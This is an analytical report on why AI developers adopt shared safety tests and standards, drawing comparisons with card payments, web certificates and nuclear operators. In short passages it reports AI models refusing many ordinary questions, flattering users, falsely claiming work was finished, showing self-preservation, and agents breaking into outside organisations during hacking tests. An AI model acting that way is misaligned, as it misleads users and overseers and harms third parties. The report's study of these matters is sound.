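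On 9 December 2025 Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the Linux Foundation, which is a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects (Anthropic, 2025, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*). Anthropic founded the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services supported it. *Anthropic donates MCP to new Agentic AI Foundation* (Mitchell, 2026) also lists Cloudflare and Bloomberg as backers. Block and OpenAI contributed projects of their own, according to Docker (2025), a software company that joined the foundation the same day.

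The Model Context Protocol project said the move would formalise its commitment to staying open, community-driven and neutral between vendors. ERP Today expected neutral governance to lower the risk for companies that build on the protocol. A company that depends on a competitor's standard runs the risk that the competitor will later change it to favour its own products, and this risk is part of the cost of switching (c in the inequality). If neutral ownership reduced c from 4 to 2.5, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

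OpenAI and Google adopted MCP while Anthropic still owned it, so neutral ownership cannot explain why they adopted it. It may help to keep them and to bring in more cautious companies. Katz and Shapiro's model suggests why an owner might gain from giving up control. A monopolist's customers expect it to keep prices high and its network small, so they are willing to pay less for its product, and the monopolist can earn more if a competitor enters. It would also do better if it could commit to serving a larger market, but customers have no reason to believe its promise. Handing a protocol to a foundation that rivals help to run may make such a promise more believable.

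Nobody has to inspect the companies that use MCP, because if an application breaks the protocol's rules, its connections stop working and its maker has a reason to fix them. But a developer can release a model that failed a safety test, and the model may still work well for the customers who buy it.

### Inspect and Petri

Two free tools for testing AI models show how widely a safety method can spread because it is useful. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released one of them, Inspect, in May 2024. The user provides a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the tasks and records the results in a standard format. It works with models from many companies, so a researcher can write a test once and use it on all of them.

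Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to look for bad behaviour that fixed questions may miss. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as a model finding evidence of fraud at the company it works for. An AI auditor then talks to the model under test, playing its users and simulating the tools it tries to use. A third model reads the conversation and scores it for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models, using 111 of these situations. Petri runs on Inspect, so here a leading developer adopted a tool built by a government.

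Outside organisations have used both Petri and Inspect. Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute had used an early version of Petri to build tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, moved its measurements from its own software to Inspect in January 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI also runs benchmarks with Inspect. METR's move is stronger evidence that Inspect is useful, because METR already had working software and switching took effort.

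These users are evaluators and researchers. There is less public evidence about rival developers, which can use either tool in private. The network effect is also probably weaker than for MCP. An application that abandons MCP loses access to thousands of servers, whereas a laboratory can use Petri to find problems in its own model even if no other laboratory uses it. Others' use brings corrections and new scenarios, but most of the value does not depend on them. If a is 3, b is 0.5 and c is 2, a firm adopts the tool whatever others do. Widespread use would then show that the tool was convenient, but would put little pressure on other firms to adopt it.

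### What a shared tool leaves open

A common tool can standardize the format of a test and reduce the work needed to run it. If five developers each adapted 20 tests to their own software, they would have to make 100 adaptations. With a common format, they would need only one version of each of the 20 tests and five connections, one to each developer's models.

Developers can use the same software and tasks and still publish scores that are not comparable. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. A developer that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20 percent. A developer that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will report 89 percent for the same model. To make their scores comparable, developers also have to agree on the number of attempts, the instructions to the model and the help it gets from other software.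 Even then, developers using the same test may all miss the same problem.

Neither Inspect nor Petri specifies how bad a score must be before a developer acts on it. A success rate of 40 percent would exceed one developer's limit of 30 percent but not another's limit of 50. Even if both set the limit at 30, one might delay its model for two months while the other added a warning and released it on time. A standard would have to specify both the limit and the response to rule out these differences, and the developers that would lose most from a strict limit have the most reason to oppose it.

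Download counts are a poor measure of adoption. MCP has 97 million monthly downloads, or 9,700 for each active server, but many are probably automatic, because software systems often download a package again whenever they rebuild a program. For a testing tool, the count can overstate or understate use, because a student may download the tool and never use it, while a large developer may download it once and run thousands of tests.

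The UK institute's use of Petri on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more closely connected to a release decision than any download figure is, but it does not show that the results changed what Anthropic released or when. There appear to be no public figures on how many developers use Petri or Inspect to decide whether to release a model, or on how often a result from either tool has delayed a release. Developers could supply much of this evidence by publishing, for each model, the limit they set before testing, the score, and any change they made because of the score.

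## Adoption as the price of access or membership

Anyone can download Inspect or Petri, so neither tool's supplier can punish a developer that runs a test and then ignores the result. A supplier has more power if it controls something other firms need, because it can grant access only to those that comply. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard require shops to meet a security standard before they can take card payments.

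Making adoption a condition of access or membership makes the standard a club good. The economist James Buchanan set out the theory in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), using examples such as a swimming pool whose members split the cost and keep outsiders out. In his theory, a club stops admitting members when the crowding caused by one more would outweigh the money that member would bring. Crowding hardly matters for a safety standard, so a standards club excludes some firms mainly to give the others a reason to comply.

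The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash applied the idea to voluntary environmental programmes in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005). A factory that joins one does work the law does not require, and in return it can use the programme's good name. Only members can use the name, although everyone nearby benefits from the cleaner air. Some members will want the name without doing the work. In Potoski and Prakash's terms, a programme has a strong "sword" if it requires outside audits, publishes the results and punishes members who break the rules. ISO 14001, the environmental management standard they studied, requires only the audits.

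An AI safety standard could work similarly, because other developers can deny a careless developer a certificate, a testing service or access to a powerful model.

### When access is worth the cost of acting

Let A be the value of access to a firm, p the chance that the gatekeeper finds a breach and withdraws access because of it, and d the cost of acting on a bad test result. A firm that ignores the result saves d and loses p·A on average, so it complies if

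p·A ≥ d.

The table applies this to firms that would each lose 20 by acting on a bad result.

| | p | A | p·A | Complies if d = 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dependent customer** | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | Yes |
| **Rival with substitutes** | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | No |
| **The same rival, always caught and excluded** | 1 | 5 | 5 | No |
| **Dependent customer, rarely excluded** | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | No |

The rival can buy or build something almost as good, so it would lose at most 5 without access, and better inspection will not change its decision. If the probability of detection (p) is 0.5, a firm will accept a loss of 20 only if access is worth at least 40 to it.

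The last row could describe a gatekeeper that finds 90 percent of breaches but excludes only a third of the offenders, because they are also its paying customers. Even a customer that depends on the gatekeeper does better by breaking the rule.

A firm can also join in good faith and break the rule later. Suppose access is worth 10 to a firm, acting on a bad result would cost it 20, and it sees a one-in-four chance of a bad result. Complying would cost it 5 on average (0.25 × 20), so it gains by joining even if it intends to comply. But once a bad result arrives, complying costs the full 20, while ignoring the result costs only 5 on average (0.5 × 10), so the firm does better by breaking the rule.

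### Card payments

Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and the Japanese network JCB agreed in 2004 on a common security standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It sets rules for how firms protect the card details they handle, for example by encrypting them and limiting which staff can see them. An outside assessor usually checks the largest merchants once a year, while most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire. The networks enforce the standard through the merchants' banks, which can pass any fines on to the merchants.

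Few shops could survive without taking cards, and pressure from the card networks got merchants to adopt the networks' data security standard. In December 2006 Visa announced that it would fine banks $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each of their large merchants that missed a 2007 deadline. It also set aside $20 million to reward banks whose merchants complied. By Visa's count, more than three-quarters of the largest American merchants had demonstrated compliance by the end of 2007.

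Companies found it harder to stay compliant. Verizon, whose assessors check companies against the standard, reported in its *Payment Security Report* series that 55.4 percent were still fully compliant at an interim check in 2016, 27.9 percent in 2019 and 43.4 percent in 2020. These companies were Verizon's clients, not a random sample of merchants. They also failed if they missed a single control. A company with a 99 percent chance of meeting each of 200 independent controls would have only a 13 percent chance of meeting them all. Many of the companies that failed therefore probably met most of the standard's requirements.

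An annual check can miss a breach that begins soon afterward. The retailer Target said assessors certified it in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing its customers' card details.

The networks have also been reluctant to use their strongest penalty, which is cutting a company off. After criminals hacked Heartland, a company that processes card payments for merchants, Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant providers in March 2009. But Visa let it keep processing payments on probation and restored it to the list within about two months. Cutting Heartland off would have hurt Visa and the many merchants that used Heartland.

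If a firm values card payments at 1,000, the threat of losing them should be enough to make it comply at a cost of 20, even if p is only 0.02. But if the firm knows that the network will only fine it, the fine replaces A. With a 50 percent chance of being caught, a fine of 30 has an expected cost of 15, which is less than the 20 it costs to comply.

### Website certificates

Google's Chrome browser enforces a narrower rule much more reliably. A secure website presents a certificate, a digital document in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google's websites and others, and someone used them to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which authorities record the certificates they issue. Website owners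 can search these logs for certificates they never requested.

Since 2018, Chrome has required certificate authorities to log all new publicly trusted certificates. When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to publishing the entry. The website presents timestamps along with its certificate. If they are missing, Chrome shows a full-page warning instead of the site.

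Detection works because software checks every connection and the website has to supply the proof. Exclusion is automatic, so nobody at Google has to decide whether to offend a particular authority. Blocking one faulty certificate does Chrome little harm, but the authority's customers would soon leave if visitors could not reach their sites. Complying is also easy, since an authority only has to send a file to a log. With p close to 1 and d close to 0, the rule would hold even if A were modest.

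Google also introduced the rule in stages, starting in 2015 with a more expensive class of certificate. Emily Stark and colleagues measured how often Chrome users ran into errors and found that certificate authorities and websites had widely adopted the system with little disruption (*Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, 2019).

Logging shows which certificates an authority has issued but does not stop it from issuing them improperly. Google moved far more slowly to punish that more serious failing. In September 2015 the logs showed that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission. After further investigations found more problems, Google announced in 2017 that Chrome would stop trusting Symantec's certificates, and it completed the removal in October 2018. Google gave the many websites that used these certificates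 time to replace them.

A cloud company could make a comparable check for AI by refusing to run a model without a signed record that a recognised evaluator had tested it. Software could verify the signature in a fraction of a second, but it could not determine whether the developer had responded properly to the result, so people would have to decide whether to exclude a large customer, as they did with Symantec.

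### Restricted cyber programmes

Leading developers already control access to models that many organisations want. In April 2026, Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic asked these partners to share what they learned where they could.

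Under Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, OpenAI asks users to prove who they are and forbids uses such as stealing data or testing systems without permission. The publicly released version of its GPT-6 Astra model refuses advanced cyber requests. When it launched the model in September 2026, OpenAI said it planned to expand access, with less restrictive safeguards, through a programme called Daybreak.

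The conditions in these programmes mainly concern how a customer uses the supplier's model, and they are easy for an honest customer to follow. If access is worth 25 times what a security firm spends on following the rules, a 4 percent chance of losing access for breaking them is enough to make compliance worthwhile. The chance is probably much higher when customers use the model through the supplier's servers, because the supplier can monitor their requests and close an account at once.

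A safety standard for other developers would need a different condition, such as a promise to test their own models and hold back any that failed. The value of p would be lower because the supplier could not check this from its servers, and d would be far higher. Many customers have no advanced models of their own to hold back. Google does, but it could use its own models and security researchers if it lost access to the supplier's model. The condition would work best on a smaller developer that builds its products on the supplier's model and would struggle to replace it.

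Competition between suppliers weakens the condition further. Suppose access to either Anthropic's or OpenAI's cyber model is worth 50 to a customer, and access to both is worth 55. A customer with both loses only 5 if one supplier excludes it. The two suppliers could restore the full penalty by setting the same conditions and excluding the same offenders, although competition law may limit such coordination.

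### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic have also given each other access for safety testing. In summer 2025 each ran safety evaluations on the other's publicly available models, and both published their results on 27 August, Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported. OpenAI called the joint evaluation the "first major cross-lab exercise in safety and alignment testing", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*.

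Each company used its own tests, so the exercise was not a trial of a common standard. The companies gave each other temporary access to their models through an application programming interface (API), and relaxed some of the usual safeguards so that testers could see more of the models' own behaviour. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic looked for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users when the model should correct them), whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help people cause harm, among other things. OpenAI tested whether Anthropic's models followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, whether they resisted attempts to get round their rules, and how often they made up facts or deceived people.

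Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 reasoning model behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, including Anthropic's. *OpenAI and Anthropic Share Models for Joint AI Safety Testing* noted that this included reinforcing harmful behaviour in users. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused up to 70 percent of questions in its hallucination tests. o3 and o4-mini refused much less often but made more errors.

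A company that counts only wrong answers would prefer the Claude models on that last test, while one that scores helpfulness might prefer OpenAI's. Outsiders learned about this trade-off because the companies published results for both. The exercise provides less evidence about compliance, since the models were already on sale and the companies had not agreed to delay or withdraw any of them. An unwelcome result could embarrass a company and leave it paying for a fix.

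A separate dispute that summer showed that two leading developers may depend little on each other. Anthropic restricted OpenAI's access to Claude for violating its terms of service, according to SQ Magazine. The terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the dispute had nothing to do with the joint tests. Losing Claude may have inconvenienced OpenAI's engineers, but the company still released GPT-5 about a week after news of the restriction broke.

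Zaremba and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, wanted to repeat the joint tests with future models and bring in other laboratories, according to Dataconomy.

### The proposed binding agreement

The two companies later discussed a legal agreement for such tests. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, published in September 2026, says the talks took place earlier that year, before a run of security incidents involving OpenAI's technology. A Chinese-language summary of the report, 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, says that the account came from one unnamed person, that lawyers for both companies took part, and that neither company would comment.

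Under the proposed terms, each company would have tested the other's commercial models through an API and promised not to keep the other's data. The agreement excluded unreleased models, so these tests would have found dangers only after customers could already use the model, when acting on a bad result might mean withdrawing a product. The reported terms also did not specify what a company would have to do if its rival found a serious problem, so the agreement might not have required either company to act on the results.

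Accounts of what happened next conflict. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) said the companies were still negotiating on 22 September. According to the Chinese summary, it was unclear whether they had finalised the agreement. Two days after Rai's article, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) said they had abandoned the agreement for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on a podcast's summary of other reporting, so this is weak evidence that the deal failed. There is no public evidence that the companies signed it.

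Ehsan suggests some obstacles to any agreement of this kind. A tester learns where a rival's model breaks, which the rival would normally keep secret. The tester could also collect the model's answers and use them to train a cheaper imitation, a practice known as distillation. A promise not to keep data addresses this only if the rival can check that the tester has honored it.

Liability could make companies more likely to act on a bad test result, but also more likely to refuse the test. If a company released a model after a competitor had warned it in writing, people harmed by the model could use the warning in court. Elon Musk, who proposed a similar scheme, said the liability "would be enormous". Suppose it adds 18 to the expected cost of ignoring a bad result. For the rival in the table, that cost would rise from 2.5, which comes from the threat of losing access, to 20.5. Even this rival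 would then comply, because complying costs 20. But a company can avoid this liability by refusing the test, and its lawyers may advise it to. Ehsan concludes that cross-testing almost certainly cannot stay voluntary.

Independent testers would be less likely to exploit a company's secrets for a rival product, but the company must still give them access. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme that followed in November, in which staff from four outside organisations became "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's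 internal messages. An assessor from Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. But the company being assessed still decides what the assessors can see, and so influences p. A certificate authority has no such control over Chrome, which won't open a site without the proof.

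### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had discussed an industry standards body before Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing on 12 September 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September.

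The Standards Authority for Frontier AI was apparently still a plan in early December 2026. An online news aggregator claimed in October that it had formally launched, but neither the three companies nor any news organisation with its own sources has confirmed this. OpenAI said in November that there were no standards for embedded evaluations, which the authority might be expected to provide. That month its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was still asking developers to agree on common limits on their models' capability, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. Neither statement rules out a quiet launch, but both fit the original target of the end of the year or early 2027.

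In Li's account, which is the fullest, the authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, accredit independent auditors, and spell out how laboratories should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that the center had the resources to keep up.

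*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founders modelled the authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Its power comes from federal law, which requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join. A broker that FINRA expels can lose its business, so brokers have about as strong a reason to remain members as they could have. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can review its penalties.

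The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but the current plan omits it. No law would require a developer to join, and Stan reports that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers. An expelled developer could keep selling its models unless customers or governments cared about membership. Suppose some customers prefer certified models, which makes a certificate worth 15. A developer that would lose 20 by delaying a model would give up the certificate instead, even if the authority caught every offender. If government departments also refused to buy uncertified models, which raised the certificate's value to 30, the authority would need to catch and expel only two-thirds of offenders to deter this developer. Governments might go further by linking safety to something else they control, such as trade.

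The authority's list of possible leaders includes the former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice for a senior post and Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, as a scientific adviser, according to Li, although the group had not yet approached everyone on the list. The value of the authority's certificate would depend on recognition from governments and customers, which prominent leaders may help it win. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry body that the three companies founded with Microsoft, was sceptical and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by setting up a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

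The authority may also begin without some of the developers whose conduct matters most, since its first round of evaluations would probably not cover Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. The authority would write the criteria for which models need testing, so it could include these developers later if their models became capable enough. But the working group had not settled how membership would work, and critics feared that the rules could keep out competitors, especially developers of open models.

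Developers that give their models away may have little to gain by joining, because they have fewer sales for a certificate to protect and the authority cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile sought another way to bind their competitors. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two companies were lobbying for the US government's requirements for advanced models to also cover Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI.

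## Adoption after incidents and under threat of regulation

OpenAI and Anthropic have a practical reason to want the same rules for Meta and SpaceXAI. If any one developer's model causes a disaster, all of them could lose customers and face stricter laws.

Suppose five developers would all be blamed for an accident at any one of them, and each would lose 100. A careless developer saves 5 a year but has a 2 percent chance of causing an accident each year. Its carelessness raises its own expected losses by 2, for a net gain of 3, but also raises the expected losses of each of the other four by 2. If all five are careless, each saves 5 a year but loses 10 on average.

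An accident can change these choices by changing what developers believe about the risk. If they decide that the yearly chance of an accident is 6 percent, each loses more from carelessness than it gains, and so takes care out of self-interest. If they decide that it is 4 percent, each still gains 1 from carelessness, and they need some way to punish it. American nuclear utilities created one after an accident in 1979.

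### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and by the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) states that every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has always been a member, and attributes the utilities' commitment to their recognition that what one of them does affects them all. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) was the first in-depth account of how nuclear safety changed after the accident.

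INPO inspects plants with the help of people who run other plants. As of 2010, it sent a team of about 20, two-thirds on loan from utilities, to each site for two weeks every two years. The inspectors watched staff at work, tested operators in simulators and graded the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president privately read out every grade to the chief executives of all 26 utilities. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

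INPO does not make its grades public. Its officials told Congress's auditors that publication would make utilities less candid and encourage them to aim only for the legal minimum, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). The auditors found that secrecy also had a drawback. In about 12 cases over two years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, did not publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities privately. One case involved incorrectly set relief valves at three plants.

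Insurance gives utilities a financial reason to follow INPO's advice. They insure their plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a company they jointly own, which charges less for plants with good INPO grades. A utility that left INPO would risk losing this cover unless it could show NEIL that it had equally good oversight. It would be hard for a utility to operate without the cover, as it would be for a shop to operate without card payments. No utility had left INPO by 2010, and INPO reported that it had never needed to suspend a member.

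The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no legal authority, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine a utility or take away its licence. The two worked together against Philadelphia Electric, the owner of the Peach Bottom plant. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy them, and in 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan to reopen it, a panel convened by INPO called the plan seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs.

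Observers disagree about why this system works. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits chief executives' involvement and harsh private criticism, not federal authority or penalties. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives more weight to the regulator, and cites the argument that the industry keeps policing itself because it always faces the threat of tighter regulation. Peach Bottom supports the second view, because INPO had complained for more than two years but the executives lost their jobs only after the NRC closed the plant.

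Shared costs alone did not make the utilities police one another. Since 1975, federal law had required every operator to help pay for a large accident at any other operator's plant. But as Trout points out, the utilities did not create an effective body to regulate themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They would have had to pay only after a large accident, which they may have thought very unlikely before then.

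An accident does not always lead to a strong institute either. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, many people suggested an INPO for offshore drilling. But oil companies use more varied technology than nuclear utilities do, and they worried that inspectors would learn their secrets and that cooperation would expose them to antitrust lawsuits. The oil companies founded the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry. INPO, by contrast, avoids promoting nuclear power because it believes this would damage its credibility.

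Nuclear plants improved a great deal under the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 percent, and most had no automatic shutdowns, INPO reported. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen by a factor of seven. But INPO was describing its own success, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also tightened its rules after 1979. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, an INPO member plant in Ohio, found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

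Utilities also had a commercial reason to improve. A plant that goes from running at 63 percent of capacity to 91 percent sells 44 percent more electricity. An INPO representative quoted in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* said that costs come down when plants help one another improve. Much of what INPO recommended may therefore have paid for itself. By contrast, an AI developer that holds back a model because of a bad test result usually loses sales, at least in the short run.

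### What AI developers have in place

AI developers have a weaker version of some parts of the nuclear system and lack others.

| Nuclear operators | Closest equivalent for AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Every operator is a member** | The Frontier Model Forum, without xAI |
| **Staff of other operators inspect each plant** | One exchange of tests between OpenAI and Anthropic, and outside assessors at OpenAI |
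| **Chief executives see one another's grades** | Public grades from outside experts, but none from rivals |
| **Insurance depends on membership** | Optional insurance against small and medium product failures |
| **A regulator can close a plant** | No federal regulator with this power, and a proposal to give it to California |

The Frontier Model Forum coordinates risk management among its members. Lawfare notes that it has no legal authority or government oversight and that membership is voluntary. Trout thinks the forum could be the start of something like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but that it has a very long way to go.

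Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, wants the law to make leading developers insure against catastrophes. He prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, because rival developers could then vote on who runs it and would share an interest in finding the careless ones among them. A mutual could also refuse to insure a developer that ignored its inspectors. He doubts that developers will set one up without a mandate, because they compete closely, don't trust one another, and are wary of joint action under antitrust law. By contrast, American utilities mostly served separate territories in 1979, so a utility that closed a plant for repairs rarely lost customers to another.

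Inspections by peers could prevent some accidents even if every developer put safety first. Suppose ten well-meaning developers each build a dangerous model, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding its own is safe. If their errors are independent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one releases its model. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If peer inspections caught half of these errors, the chance would fall to about 22 percent.

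INPO now has trouble recruiting the many new companies, some founded by technology entrepreneurs, that want to build novel reactors. *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. These companies do not yet operate commercial plants, so they may join later. An AI start-up can release a model without the years of construction and licensing that a reactor requires, so rivals have less time to persuade it to join a shared safety programme.

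### How safety frameworks spread

AI developers began to publish safety frameworks before their industry had any accident like Three Mile Island. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to test its models for dangerous capabilities as they grew more powerful and to pause if its safeguards fell behind, a promise it has since weakened. The policy drew on work by METR. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

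Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out the level at which a risk would be intolerable and what the company would do to stay below it. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. By March 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks.

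Anthropic's leaders hoped for what they call a "race to the top". If a successful developer shows that it can be careful and still compete, customers and skilled engineers may start to prefer careful developers, and rivals then have to be as careful. The spread of safety frameworks seems to support this, but government requests, pressure from staff and the prospect of new laws could also have led developers to adopt them.

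Government requests are the explanation that best fits when developers published their safety policies. In autumn 2023, before the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, including their plans for handling more capable models. OpenAI replied that it was developing such a policy. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul commitments. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published frameworks or drafts in the first half of February 2025, just as the Paris deadline arrived. Competition for customers or engineers would not explain why all four published in the same fortnight.

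Anthropic's example still mattered, because it gave governments a model for what to request. The Seoul commitments resemble Anthropic's policy, which includes danger levels, tests and a promise to stop development if the risks are too high. Anthropic and METR had already worked out what a framework should contain, so other companies could write one with little work, and governments then gave them a reason to do so by a deadline. If governments had made the same request in 2022, companies would probably have written vaguer documents.

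The effect of expected regulation is harder to separate from the effect of government requests. In December 2023, European negotiators agreed on safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and these duties took effect in August 2025. A developer that expected such duties could prepare for them, and perhaps influence them, by writing its own framework early. This motive would also explain why frameworks appeared in 2024 and early 2025, but not why so many appeared in the same two weeks.

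Pressure from staff leaves less public evidence. Thirteen current and former employees of leading developers signed an open letter in June 2024 asking for the right to warn the public about risks, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already published their frameworks. Staff may have argued for those frameworks in private. Staff influence also has limits. In October 2026, three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them and that fear was holding back safety work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. OpenAI said the researchers had broken its rules on handling sensitive information.

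### When competition favours safety

*Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (OpenAI, 2019) describes when developers should expect to gain from taking precautions that their rivals also take. Developers need to trust one another and to gain a lot if everyone is careful. It also helps if a careful firm loses little when a rival cheats, if the rival gains little by cheating, and if everyone suffers when safety fails. OpenAI gives the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as an example of the effect of a shared loss.

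In the costly-standard game from the start of the report, A gained a point by skipping the test whatever B did, so trusting B was not enough to make A test. Suppose a law or a boycott by customers reduces the gain from cheating, so that A gets 2.5 instead of 4 when it skips the test and B does not. As before, A gets 3 if both test, 1 if it alone tests and 2 if neither does. Let q be the chance, in A's view, that B tests, which measures trust. A now tests if

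3q + (1 − q) > 2.5q + 2(1 − q),

which is true when q is above two-thirds. If an accident also convinces A that it would suffer when nobody tests, and the 2 falls to 1.5, A tests if q is above one-half. Trust becomes useful once cheating pays less than cooperation.

OpenAI gives examples of rules that change these payoffs. European law bans most lead solder in electronics, so a manufacturer that complies loses little to a rival that doesn't, because the rival cannot sell its products in Europe. Makers of USB plugs, like users of the Model Context Protocol, have no reason to break the standard, because a plug in the wrong shape doesn't fit.

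Competition can also improve AI models without any agreement. If a model flatters its users or claims to have finished work it has not done, customers complain, and the developer wants to fix the fault before its rivals fix theirs. But customers are less likely to notice that a model could help someone make a weapon, and most of them would not be harmed if it did.

A race to the top may also improve the average developer without improving the worst one. Meta published its framework about 17 months after Anthropic did. During that time anyone could download and run Meta's models, and a high standard at Anthropic did not protect against their misuse. A careful developer also has to trust every rival. A developer with five rivals might gain from testing only if all five test, and be willing to test only if the chance of that is at least two-thirds. If it thinks each rival is 90 percent likely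 to test, and that they decide independently, the chance that all five test is 59 percent, so it will not test.

### The pledges of September 2026

The AI industry had its own accidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Nobody died, but these incidents gave developers and the public a reason to reassess the danger.

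On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. An evaluator that works inside a company for an extended period is more likely to learn about a problem while engineers can still change the model than one that receives a finished model for a week.

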